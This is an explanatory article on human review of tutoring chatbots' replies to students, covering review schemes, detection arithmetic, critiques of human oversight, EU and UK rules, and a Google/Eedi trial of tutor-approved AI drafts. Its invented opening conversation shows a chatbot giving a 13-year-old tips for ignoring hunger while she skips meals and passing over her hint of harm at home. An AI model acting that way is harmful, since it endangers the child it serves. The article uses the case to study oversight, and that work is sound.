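# Can people review what chatbots say to students at scale?

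## What it means for a person to review a chatbot's replies to students

A tutoring chatbot is a program that helps students with schoolwork by answering their messages in ordinary language. Most run on a large language model, a kind of AI that learns from huge amounts of text and writes a new answer each time, so nobody at the school or the company has read an answer before the program produces it. The usual remedy is human review, in which a person reads some or all of what the chatbot writes and can correct it, stop it or tell another adult about it. This work is most naturally counted in replies, each of which is one message from the chatbot to a student.

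In an invented conversation, a 13-year-old gives a chatbot a homework problem about an $80 jacket that a shop marks down by 25 percent and then by another 10 percent, and writes that she doesn't get it. The chatbot solves the whole problem for her, saying that 25 percent off leaves $60 and 10 percent off that leaves $56. She thanks it and mentions that she can't think straight because she is skipping meals until her swim meet on Saturday. The chatbot wishes her luck and gives her two tips for not noticing the hunger. She then writes that she has to finish before her mom's boyfriend gets in, because last time he made her sleep in the car, and asks whether the answer is definitely $56. The chatbot replies that this sounds stressful, confirms the answer and offers another practice problem.

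That makes three replies with four things wrong in them, counting the repeated 56 once.

### What a reviewer has to catch

The factual error is the easiest to see. Ten percent of $60 is $6, so the jacket costs $54, and anyone who can do the sum can spot the mistake from the problem and the reply alone. Other factual errors require more information to catch. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes AI feedback on statistics exams that called students' answers wrong because it ignored an intermediate value given in the task. A reviewer without the task sheet would probably have missed the error.

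Even if the chatbot had written $54, its reply would have been poor teaching, because the girl did none of the work. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) splits the quality of a tutor's response to a student's mistake into eight parts, including whether the tutor locates the mistake, whether the student can tell what to do next, and whether the tutor reveals the answer, which counts against the tutor even if the answer is wrong. Maurya and colleagues judge a response against the conversation that led up to it, and a reviewer has to do the same. Under the Department for Education's *Generative AI* standards for products in England's schools, updated in January 2026, a chatbot should show a full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt, so the same sentence can be a fault in the first reply and good practice in the fifth. Giving away part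 of an answer is a gray area, since the instructions to evaluators in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) allow that a tutor may sometimes need to share the result of a substep. Khan Academy, the nonprofit behind the tutoring chatbot Khanmigo, tracks math errors separately from giving the answer away, which seems right, since a reviewer who checks only facts will pass a lot of bad tutoring.

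The hunger tips are harmful content, but a reviewer who didn't see the girl's message might take them for advice on getting through a long meeting. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) argue that a reply can contain nothing prohibited and still leave a child worse off. In one scenario they gave to social workers and therapists, a 14-year-old asks for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. A cheerful list of gifts would pass any check for banned material. They argue that refusals can also leave a child worse off, because a young person already reluctant to ask for help may take a refusal as a reason not to ask again. Reviewers can also be too strict. Cha and colleagues object to treating a teenager's question about what happens when someone drinks too much at a party as improper.

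The student's message about the car fits the term "passive disclosure of external harm", which *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) uses for a message in which a child reveals ongoing harm without asking for help. The paper draws on child-protection research, which describes children who disclose harm bit by bit, in the middle of talk about something else, or as a story about a friend, and who then take it back. Apart from the arithmetic, nothing in the chatbot's last reply is false or forbidden, but the reply leaves out things it should have included. According to *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots in conversations about adolescent mental health, a safe reply to such a message would acknowledge the concern without blame, check for immediate danger and suggest a feasible route to protection. "This sounds stressful" partly acknowledges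 the concern, but it doesn't check for danger or suggest a route to protection.

A reviewer who saw only the chatbot's side of this conversation would read a friendly line and an offer of more practice. To recognize the problem, the reviewer needs the student's messages, quite possibly including those from earlier days, and ideally some knowledge of the family. Even then the judgment is hard. Egal and Taskin point out that children routinely say things like "my dad yelled at me", and that a detector sensitive enough to catch the real disclosures will also flag thousands of ordinary complaints. A disclosure also differs from the other faults in that fixing the reply isn't enough. An adult has to find out about the car and do something.

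The more common problems tend to be less urgent. Wrong facts and answers given away are common in homework help, while harmful replies and mishandled disclosures are much rarer. Similarly, in data from the school-safety company Securly, reported by Education Week (2026), possible signs of violence, cyberbullying or self-harm made up a small part of the problem chats, though Securly was classifying students' interactions with AI and did not grade the chatbots' replies. A wrong fact can usually wait for the next lesson, unless the student has a test in the morning, but a harmful reply or mishandled disclosure needs attention right away. Schools' software already reflects this split to some extent. MagicSchool's *Student Moderations* sends urgent alerts to a counselor or administrator, and leaves a student's request that the AI do the whole assignment for the teacher to look at when there is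 time.

### Who reads, and when

Approval before sending means that a person reads each of the chatbot's replies and approves, edits or replaces it before the student sees it. This work calls for a teacher or tutor who knows the subject. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial in which expert tutors reviewed replies this way. It is the only form of review that could have kept the $56, the hunger tips and the line about stress from reaching the girl.

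In live monitoring, a teacher watches conversations on a dashboard while students are typing. By the time the teacher can read a reply, the student already has it, but the teacher can walk over to the student's desk. A teacher with a full class may not read much of the text. The dashboard described in SchoolAI's *Your Guide to Mission Control* puts AI-generated labels such as "Frustrated" or "Needs Guidance" beside students' names, and a busy teacher will presumably look at those first. Live monitoring also requires someone to be watching, and the invented conversation sounds like it takes place at home in the evening, when most teachers have stopped working. SchoolAI's *Student Safety* describes a setting that limits one of its student chats to the hours when staff are available, but students then can't use that chat for help in the evening.

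Review after sending means reading replies or conversations that the student has already seen, whether ten minutes or a month later. Teachers do it when they open a class's chat histories, parents do it where a product gives them access, and company staff do it to see how their chatbot is performing. Live monitoring is, strictly speaking, also review after sending, with a very short delay. Schemes of this kind differ mostly in how people choose which conversations to read.

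In review of flags, software selects the messages or conversations that people review. A flag is the automatic mark that sends one to a person. An alert is a notice to school staff or parents about a flagged item, and companies differ on whether anybody checks the item before the alert goes out. According to Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?*, the alert goes automatically to the parent who gave the child access or, for a district's student working on an assignment, to the teacher who set it. That adult may well be the first person to read the exchange. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* says that a small team of trained reviewers at the company looks first, and that a linked parent may then receive a notification but cannot read the conversation. Some districts use a contractor, such as Gaggle, whose staff review what its software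 flags. In the invented case, it matters a good deal who gets the alert, because the boyfriend might see a notice sent home. Egal and Taskin raise this objection to treating parents as the obvious people to tell.

In a sampling audit, people review a sample of replies to estimate error rates across all of them. Company staff or hired specialists usually do this, though a district could run its own audit. *What I Learned from Khan Academy About A/B Testing AI*, a post by GrowthBook, whose testing software Khan Academy uses, describes how such work can become partly automated. Subject experts labeled student transcripts by hand, and the team adjusted an AI model until its labels closely matched theirs. That model now scores about a fifth of Khanmigo's chat data every night. Only the hand labeling is human review. An audit also can't help the girl unless her conversation is in the sample, and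 even then it probably won't help her in time.

All of these involve a person, but that doesn't ensure that anyone reviews the chatbot's replies. A teacher may have access to the chat log, for example, but never have time to read it. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum on constitutional law, raises the question of whether a human's mere presence in automated decisions in general implies accountability or is largely symbolic. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), says in a checklist on human intervention that how well oversight works depends heavily on how an organization designs it and carries it out, and that riskier uses call for more formal and robust checks.

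### Misses, false alarms and the rates behind them

Comparing review schemes requires counting the bad replies they catch. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot sends 1,000 replies, 10 of which are harmful or wrong. A reviewer or a screening system checks all 1,000 and marks the ones that look bad.

| | Marked as harmful or wrong | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or wrong replies | 8 | 2 (misses) | 10 |
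| Sound replies | 32 (false alarms) | 958 | 990 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

A miss is a harmful or wrong item that the reviewer or system lets through, and there are two. A false alarm is a harmless item that it marks as harmful or wrong, and there are 32. Three rates follow:

- Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful or wrong: 10 out of 1,000, or 1 percent.
- The detection rate is the share of harmful or wrong items that the reviewer or system catches: 8 out of 10, or 80 percent.
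- Precision is the share of marked items that truly are harmful or wrong: 8 out of 40, or 20 percent.

The last two are easy to confuse. The system in the table catches most of the bad replies, but four out of five of its marks are mistakes. Companies often accept that trade-off deliberately. SchoolAI tells teachers that an alert is "not a verdict" and that it would rather show them something harmless than miss something that matters. Khan Academy's *Why did Khanmigo flag my conversation?* says that a system built to put safety first will sometimes flag appropriate conversations.

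Precision also depends on how common bad replies are, even when the reviewer's skill stays the same. Suppose only 1 reply in 1,000 is bad, and the reviewer still detects 80 percent of bad replies and wrongly flags about 3.2 percent of sound ones (32 in 990). On average, the reviewer then catches 0.8 bad replies per 1,000 and still raises about 32 false alarms, so precision drops from 20 percent to a little over 2 percent. The worry about ordinary complaints that look like disclosures is based on this arithmetic.

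Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is nearly useless here. A reviewer who approves all 1,000 replies without reading them is right 99 percent of the time but catches none of the bad ones.

The table shows how many bad replies were let through, which a real school would not know. A district that reads only the marked replies finds that 8 of the 40 are bad and can work out its precision. It cannot work out its detection rate, because the two bad replies it missed are among the 960 that nobody opened. Pooling the four kinds of error also hides which kinds were missed. If nine of the ten bad replies are arithmetic slips and the tenth is the reply about the car, a district could detect 80 percent of them and still miss the only urgent one.

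### Three tests of feasibility

People can review a chatbot's output if there are enough reviewer hours, the delay is short enough, and the reviewers catch enough of the errors.

The hours a review scheme needs equal the number of items people must read multiplied by the time each one takes. False alarms count in full, because a reviewer has to open a harmless conversation to learn that it is harmless. The time per item depends on the fault. A reviewer can check a wrong sum in one look, but has to read back through the whole conversation to check a possible disclosure.

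The delay that matters depends on whether a person reviews replies before they are sent. If so, it is the time a student waits for an answer. Khan Academy treats even the chatbot's own response time as a core measure because faster replies keep students focused. If replies go straight out, the delay that matters is the time until an adult learns of something serious. The Department for Education asks that high-risk alerts reach a school's safeguarding lead, the staff member responsible for child protection, "within an agreed timescale", which is decided locally. A student probably needs a math hint within seconds, but if a child may be sleeping in a car that night, an adult needs to know before then.

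The share of errors a reviewer needs to catch also depends on the kind of error. A school might accept a reviewer who misses one in five arithmetic mistakes, but few would accept the same rate for disclosures. The tests also conflict, because slower reading should catch more errors but takes more hours and lengthens the queue.

If a hypothetical school district had 50,000 students and each received 20 chatbot replies a week, the total would be 1,000,000 replies a week. At the rates in the table, 10,000 of those would be harmful or wrong. The screening would flag 8,000 of them and miss 2,000. It would also flag 32,000 sound replies, so people would have 40,000 replies to review each week.

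## Four views on how much people should review

The example district could ask people to read all 1,000,000 replies a week, only the 40,000 that its software flags, or a sample of a few hundred. Each option has supporters, but some researchers suspect that human review at this scale does much less to protect students than to reassure the adults around them.

### Approving every reply

The case for approval before sending starts with the school's duty to the child. Parents can't supervise lessons, so they rely on the school, which is still responsible when it hands a lesson to somebody else. English law has a version of this principle. *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) concerned a ten-year-old girl who suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. In the UK Supreme Court's leading judgment, Lord Sumption held that the education authority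 owed her a duty of care that it could not delegate. The authority would be liable if the contractor's staff were negligent, even if it had chosen the contractor carefully. He reached this conclusion partly because a child depends on the school for protection and has no control over how the school arranges it.

The judgment is about who is responsible for a mistake, and it doesn't require a teacher to watch the contractor all the time. But supporters of approval before sending can argue that a swimming instructor, unlike a chatbot, is a trained adult who can see that a child is in trouble and may lose a job over a mistake. So if a school lets a chatbot message a 13-year-old, they can argue, a qualified person should take responsibility for each message, as a teacher does for what he or she says in class.

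Harmful replies are rare, but that doesn't help much because nobody knows in advance which ones they will be. Reviewing replies after they are sent is always too late for the first student who gets a harmful one.

Eedi, the online math company whose tutors reviewed an AI model's replies in the trial mentioned earlier, followed the principle closely. According to The 74's *AI tutors, with a little human help, offer 'reliable' instruction, study finds*, the tutors could revise each drafted message until they would feel comfortable sending it themselves. This standard is demanding because it makes the reply the tutor's own. Requiring approval of every reply seems to have more appeal than organized support as a permanent policy for ordinary schools. Khanmigo, MagicSchool and SchoolAI don't work that way, and Eedi itself has a different approach in mind.

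### Letting software screen and people judge

Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, told The 74 that schools could use AI as a "front line" tutor. People would step in when a student derails the conversation or has a misconception too persistent for the AI to handle. This is largely because there are too few tutors. Eedi employs about 25, available from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m., and Groot said that giving students broader access would take "an army of tutors".

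Groot also thinks the AI has an advantage in routine conversations. Eedi gives it a record of what a student has covered over the past 20 weeks, including topics the student struggled with, and a tutor who has to answer quickly can't read all of that. If Groot is right, people help most when a conversation has gone wrong, so using software to find those conversations makes better use of the 25 tutors than requiring them to read everything.

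School-safety companies make a similar argument about danger. In *Unlocking Student Safety*, a post for the monitoring company Gaggle, McIntosh-Goldman (2025) argues that AI working alone would swamp schools with false alarms and still miss threats that depend on context. Software might flag both "Hit me with the next question" and "My mother hit me again" because both contain "hit me", but a person sees at once that only the second is about violence. McIntosh-Goldman writes that this kind of discernment "is only possible with human review", and Gaggle's reviewers passed along less than 3 percent of what the AI flagged that school year. Gaggle sells this service, mostly to monitor what students write rather than what chatbots answer, but the reasoning applies fairly directly to chatbots.

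At Khan Academy and MagicSchool, the parent, teacher or counselor who gets the alert may know the student and so judge the context better than a contractor could. Software can also screen every message, even at 11 p.m. on a Sunday, which no school could ask its staff to do.

### Auditing samples and repairing the chatbot

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician whose ideas shaped Japanese manufacturing after the Second World War, made the general case for this approach in *Out of the Crisis* (1986), where he told managers to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality". An inspector finds a bad part only after the factory has made it, and the factory will keep making more until somebody fixes the process.

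This applies well to chatbots, because one program writes all of a district's replies. If it makes mistakes on problems with successive discounts, it will probably make them for hundreds of students. A team that notices the pattern in a sample and has the chatbot use a calculator helps everyone who later asks a similar question, while a reviewer who changes $56 to $54 in one reply helps only the girl who asked. The nearest example from schools is Khan Academy's work with hand-labeled transcripts, which lets the team measure how often Khanmigo makes mistakes and test whether a new version does better.

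Reading fewer conversations also leaves time to read them properly. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that tested AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with several steps. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. Its final numbers fell within the accepted range, so anyone checking only the output would have accepted them. When the researchers went through the steps, they found that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average.

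A tutoring reply can fail in much the same way, by reaching the correct answer of $54 with an explanation that would give the wrong price on the next problem. An auditor who spends ten minutes on a conversation has a good chance of noticing the error. Supporters of audits would say that a tutor with a student waiting is much less likely to notice it.

### The suspicion that review mostly reassures

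Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, has probably made the best-known case against relying on human overseers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found two problems. The evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight the policies call for. By relying on that oversight anyway, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools, and for agencies and vendors to avoid blame when the tools cause harm. On this view, a useless safeguard is worse than none, because a district that knew nobody was checking might have chosen its chatbot more carefully.

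Green studied government decisions about people, not homework help, but has extended the argument to companies. Green co-wrote a Slate op-ed, excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), warning policymakers and companies against presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote to harm. Some of Green's reasons are practical. Discussing human review of banned Gmail accounts in the Financial Times, Green pointed out that overseers are "on a tight schedule", according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

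Passi and Singh are more concerned with who takes the blame. They borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, a worker with little control over a machine can take the blame for its failures, which protects the people who built or bought it. In a school, that worker could easily be the teacher. If the chatbot's reply about the car came to light a month later, neither the company nor the district would have to explain when the teacher was supposed to read it. The company could show that the teacher had access to the conversation the whole time, and the district could show that its policy made the teacher responsible for checking.

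Passi and Singh argue that people can only step in effectively if they know what the system can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. Companies tend to supply the means of stepping in, such as an approval prompt or a pause button, because these are easier to build than a readable account of what the system did. They cite a test in which five AI agents were asked which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking their work would have meant reading 7,230 words. Passi and Singh distinguish agents from chatbots, and a chatbot's reply to a student is much easier to inspect. But they also argue that systems that work correctly most of the time can be harder to oversee because people become complacent, and this could apply to chatbots too.

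In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth argues that review can go wrong when reviewers have too much to check or too little to do. Hallsworth cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers, in which those who had to oversee AI a lot reported 12 percent more mental fatigue. Hallsworth also imagines teachers who have AI draft their grading and "then apply a light edit - perhaps". With so little to do, their attention drifts, and over time they may lose some of the skill they need to spot mistakes.

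Hallsworth thinks fluent writing makes both problems worse. Because a language model can hedge, add caveats and explain itself, it seems as if it would flag its own mistakes. Reviewers then relax, and if they later discover that the caveats mean little, they have to work much harder to check anything. Since one problem calls for less reviewing and the other for more engagement, adding reviewers or hours won't necessarily help.

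None of these writers wants students to use a chatbot without human oversight. Passi and Singh think people will always need to oversee agents, and want organizations to assign them that work only if they also give them the time, training and authority to do it. Green would shift the effort to before an algorithm is adopted. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its plan for human oversight works, and the public would review that case before the agency could go ahead. A school board could require the same kind of evidence from a chatbot company by asking what share of deliberately planted errors its reviewers catch.

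### What the law and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Companies must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, disregard or override that output in any particular situation, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

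So Hallsworth overstates slightly in writing that the Act doesn't address at all whether overseers will have the attention for the job. But being aware of automation bias does little to prevent it, and a reviewer with a long queue at the end of the day may still click "approve". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

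Article 14 doesn't require anybody to read each output. It comes close only for remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people at a distance by features such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The EU's lawmakers could have required a person to check each result first in education too, but they didn't.

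*AI in Education* (Limante, 2026) sets out the four educational uses of AI on the Act's high-risk list: deciding on admissions and placements, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating during tests. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026), evaluating learning outcomes would cover systems that contribute to a final grade or qualification. Tutoring systems that give students feedback as they learn should fall outside the category, even though a tutor constantly judges whether a student has understood.

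Whether a chatbot is high-risk depends on what the school does with its output. The European Commission gives the example of a learning assistant that writes a report on each student at the end of every unit. The assistant is high-risk if teachers use those reports when they decide on grades. A district could therefore bring its chatbot under Article 14 by counting the chatbot's reports toward grades, even if its replies to students stayed the same.

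The Act's educational category covers systems based on their effect on a student's record, not on other kinds of harm. A program that marks quizzes would therefore need human oversight under Article 14. The chatbot that gave a 13-year-old the hunger tips probably would not, because the tips don't affect anyone's grade or admission.

The high-risk rules on education do not apply yet, even to the quiz marker. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The Commission published its guidelines in draft in May 2026. In a companion volume, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), it notes that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

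England's standards apply more directly to this problem because the Department for Education wrote them for generative AI products in schools, including tutoring chatbots. Under the standards, these products should filter harmful content, keep records of what students and chatbots write, and alert staff to serious items. This is a version of review of flags, since a person steps in when the software raises an alert and staff don't have to read every reply.

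US federal guidance is looser and leaves schools to decide how much a person should read. The Department of Education made "humans in the loop" the first recommendation of its 2023 report *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning*, and in July 2025 it listed "educator-led" among its principles for schools that spend federal money on AI. Beyond education, a human in the loop is fast becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government use of AI, from the White House's national framework to state bills, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

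No text from the EU, England or the US federal government requires a school to approve a chatbot's replies before students see them. A company can promise "human oversight" in good faith and satisfy all of this guidance while its staff read only a tiny part of what its chatbot writes.

### Where the disagreement is about facts

People who disagree about how much to review often agree about the girl in the invented conversation, and would all want an adult to learn about the car that evening. They disagree mainly about what reviewers and software can do, and most of that can be measured.

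Approval before sending depends on the most assumptions. A district has to find enough reviewer hours to cover every reply, including those students request at night, and the wait has to be short enough that students don't give up or go to another chatbot. Reviewers have to stay alert through long runs of good replies and be willing to overrule a well-written, confidently worded draft when they see a problem. If they approve nearly everything by habit, the review costs the district a great deal and delays replies but does little else.

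Reviewing only what the software flags takes far fewer people, so hours and waiting matter less, but it depends on the quality of the flags. If the software misses the message about the car, no reviewer will see it. Too many false alarms would bring back the problem of hours. The work may also be hard to sustain, because reviewers would have to read the most upsetting material week after week. Content moderators, who review posts for social media companies, have done similar work for years, so there is a record to consult.

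The main question about sampling audits is how much a sample can reveal. A few hundred replies may be enough to estimate how often the chatbot gets math wrong, but still contain no disclosures. An audit is also useful only if the company fixes the problems the auditors find.

Green, Passi and Singh, and Hallsworth expect people to be bad at staying alert and overruling the machine, but they could be wrong about tutoring. If trained tutors reliably catch errors and readily rewrite bad drafts, the claim that review mostly just reassures people is much weaker, at least for schools that can afford those tutors.

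Some of the disagreement would remain no matter how much evidence there was. One parent may believe that no child should receive a message that no adult has read, regardless of the cost or the wait. Another may accept some bad replies so that students can get help at 10 p.m., when they would otherwise have none.

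## A trial in which tutors approved every reply

In May and June 2025, Google and Eedi ran a randomized trial in which tutors had to approve each message an AI drafted before it went to a student. Their report, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, covers 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools and 17 tutors, all qualified teachers. The trial was small, and the researchers call it exploratory, but Eedi's software logged what the tutors did with each of the AI's 3,617 drafts.

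### How the trial worked

The students used Eedi in their normal math lessons for about an hour a week. The platform gives them multiple-choice questions with one right answer and three wrong ones that each point to a known misconception. If a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered a type of help chosen at random.

The researchers first randomly assigned 91 students to prewritten hints and 74 to live tutoring by text chat. Then, each time one of those 74 students needed help, the platform randomly chose either a tutor working alone or LearnLM, Google's AI model for teaching, with a tutor supervising. The same student could get a human tutor for one question and LearnLM for the next, which made the comparison fairer than it would otherwise have been with only 74 students. The chat window looked the same either way. Students had agreed beforehand that their tutors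 might use AI, but they weren't told when it was being used.

LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. Its instructions were to write short Socratic messages, which use questions to help a student find the mistake without giving the answer. The tutor then approved the draft, edited it or wrote a new one.

The tutors had an easier job than someone reviewing the invented conversation about the jacket, because each chat started with a question the tutor could see, stayed mostly on that question and took place during class. A student could still have mentioned skipping meals, but that seems much less likely than in an open-ended homework chat in the evening.

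### What the tutors changed

The tutors approved 2,691 drafts, or 74.4 percent, without edits. The figure is 76.4 percent including drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, nearly always to delete or swap an emoji. Eedi's press release gives 82.3 percent for the same thing, but the counts in the trial report support the lower figure.

The tutors edited or rewrote the other 926 drafts, usually changing only a few words. The researchers sorted these edits by their main purpose. Pacing accounted for 44.3 percent, clarity about facts or context for 33.6 percent, and tone for 19.5 percent.

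When tutors edited for pacing, they mostly did it to let students stop. LearnLM would congratulate a student on a right answer and then ask the student to explain it. One tutor described the usual reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Tutors also edited for tone, to make messages sound more like they came from a person who knew the student. One tutor liked to greet students she had already helped, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier sessions.

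So the tutors were mostly teaching when they reviewed drafts. They fixed replies that were true and harmless but didn't quite suit the student, and software that screens for harmful content would probably have passed nearly all of them. This supports having tutors approve replies for reasons that have little to do with safety.

But a person doesn't have to read every reply to fix problems like these. LearnLM had instructions to "use a creative variety of emojis", and qualified teachers then spent time deleting them. It also had instructions to end the session once the student had resolved the misconception, but it could "dig deeper" in case the student was guessing, which may be why it kept asking questions. As supporters of sampling audits would expect, somebody who noticed these problems in a sample of transcripts could have rewritten two lines of the instructions and perhaps prevented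 a few hundred edits.

### Why the error count is a minimum

The researchers found no harmful content in LearnLM's drafts and factual errors in five of them, about 0.1 percent of the total. In one, LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3. Another had the Chinese word for "triangle" in the middle of an English sentence. In the other three, LearnLM got a detail of the exercise or the student's answer wrong. For example, it wrote "certain" when the student had chosen "impossible".

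How much this shows depends on which drafts the researchers reread after the trial. According to the trial report's methods, they closely examined the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten, but only counted those approved unchanged. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first sorted the edits by purpose. Two researchers then refined the categories, and two expert tutors compared each draft with its edited version. Eedi's press release nevertheless refers to a "full audit of all AI-generated messages", and the trial report also describes auditing everything.

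The count therefore includes only errors in drafts that tutors changed during the trial. If a tutor approved a wrong statement, it went to the student, and the draft was among the 2,691 that nobody checked again. LearnLM made at least five errors. The total would be five or six if the tutors caught nine in ten, or about ten if they caught half.

We can't tell from the trial how many errors the tutors missed. That hardly matters for judging LearnLM, since even ten errors in 3,617 drafts would be a very good record, but it matters a lot for judging the tutors. A high approval rate could mean that the drafts were good or that tutors trusted them too readily. The tutors were clearly reading the drafts, since they removed emojis, but an emoji is easier to notice than a plausible wrong number. A second group of tutors could have settled much of this in a few hours by reading 500 of the approved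 drafts without knowing what the first group had decided.

The finding of no harmful content has the same gap, though a tutor would be less likely to overlook something harmful. A few thousand drafts are also too few to rule out rare harms. Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, a newsletter post about the trial, makes the evidence sound stronger by reporting no safeguarding issues in "over 3,000 conversations". The trial had over 3,000 messages, but its main analysis covers 467 conversations with LearnLM. The number of conversations matters more for disclosures, which often emerge over several messages.

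### What the students learned

The table shows the estimated success rate after each kind of help. Each range in parentheses is a 95 percent credible interval, which means the true rate has a 95 percent chance of falling inside it under the researchers' statistical model.

| Outcome | Written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with tutor approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the same question correctly on the second try | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
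| Answered any later question in the unit correctly | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
| Answered the first question of the next unit correctly | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

Both kinds of tutoring were clearly better than the hints at helping students correct mistakes, and they worked about equally well. Students did 5.5 percentage points better on the next unit after a session with LearnLM than after one with a tutor alone. The interval for that difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so LearnLM's advantage could be large or nonexistent. The researchers estimated a 93.6 percent probability that the advantage is real.

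Groot suspects that Eedi's experienced tutors diagnosed and fixed misconceptions quickly, while LearnLM made students work through the reasoning. If Groot is right, the pacing edits are less clearly helpful, because tutors were cutting short the questioning that may have produced the gain. But students who have lost patience probably don't learn much from more questions.

The trial can't show what the tutors' review added because no students used LearnLM without a tutor's approval. It compares a tutor plus AI with a tutor alone, so it shows only what the AI may have added. A qualified teacher vetted every message and changed about a quarter of them. The results therefore don't show whether AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own", although *Research Notes*, from the Stanford education research group SCALE, reads them as a sign that it can.

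### Eleven seconds per reply

The researchers couldn't measure how much time approval saved in the main trial, because tutors switched between supervising LearnLM and tutoring alone within the same hour. So they later ran a small role-play in which six tutors did their usual job and six others pretended to be students. The pretend students opened a new session every minute until the tutor pressed a "HELP" button or a session went quiet for more than a minute. The researchers then counted the open sessions.

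| | Tutor alone | Tutor approving LearnLM's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous sessions at the limit | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Average length of a session | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Sessions per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Cost per session | £0.997 | £0.861 |

The hourly figures are the number of simultaneous sessions times 60, divided by the session length in minutes. For LearnLM that is 3.5 × 60 ÷ 5.1, or about 41.2. The costs assume a tutor paid £35.29 an hour, an average UK rate for online tutoring, plus £0.0037 per session for computing.

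A tutor would have roughly 11 seconds to review each draft. LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts over 467 sessions, or about 7.7 per session. The session count excludes sessions that students requested themselves, so the true average could be a little lower, but the researchers separately describe a typical session as about eight turns. A tutor handling 41.2 sessions an hour would therefore review about 320 drafts in that time.

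In those 11 seconds the tutor has to remember which conversation this is, read the student's message and the draft, check the math and, about a quarter of the time, change something. The figure describes tutors at the point where they could no longer cope, so it is better treated as a limit than as a normal working speed. The real limit may be slower. According to the note under the researchers' cost table, the session lengths come from the main trial, where tutors weren't necessarily at their limit, and sessions probably run longer when a tutor is overloaded. The role-play also involved only six tutors and tested how many chats they could handle at once, not how long they could keep doing it.

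Having tutors approve LearnLM's replies saved surprisingly little labor. A session took about 102 seconds of a tutor's time without LearnLM and 87 seconds with it. Tutors handled about 50 percent more sessions at once, but each session lasted about 30 percent longer, probably in large part because LearnLM's replies kept including questions. If sessions had stayed at 3.9 minutes, a tutor handling 3.5 at a time would have finished about 54 an hour instead of about 41.

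Typing was also a small part of a tutor's job. A tutor's message is often a single line, such as "What's 2x – 10x?", and the harder work is understanding what the student has written and where it went wrong. Tutors who approve drafts still have to do that work to tell whether a draft fits. LearnLM saved them some typing and some thought about what to ask, but gave them another message to read.

The tutors were more enthusiastic. In a survey after the trial, 14 of the 17 chose "supporting multiple students at the same time" as LearnLM's most useful feature, and one said she was disappointed when a session had no AI suggestions. This doesn't really conflict with the cost figures, since keeping three or four conversations going probably feels productive even if each one takes longer to finish.

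Computing makes up less than half a percent of the cost of a supervised session, and nearly all the rest pays for the tutor's time. This gives companies a strong reason to stop checking every message once they trust the AI, as Eedi plans to do.

Better AI wouldn't much change the time it takes to approve replies. The version of LearnLM in the trial came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have superseded, and the trial report recommends Gemini 2.5 Pro to anyone repeating the work. A newer model would probably need fewer edits, but a tutor would still have to read every draft to know whether it needed any. The 74.4 percent figure is therefore likely to go out of date much faster than the 11 seconds.

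### Larger trials and trials without approval

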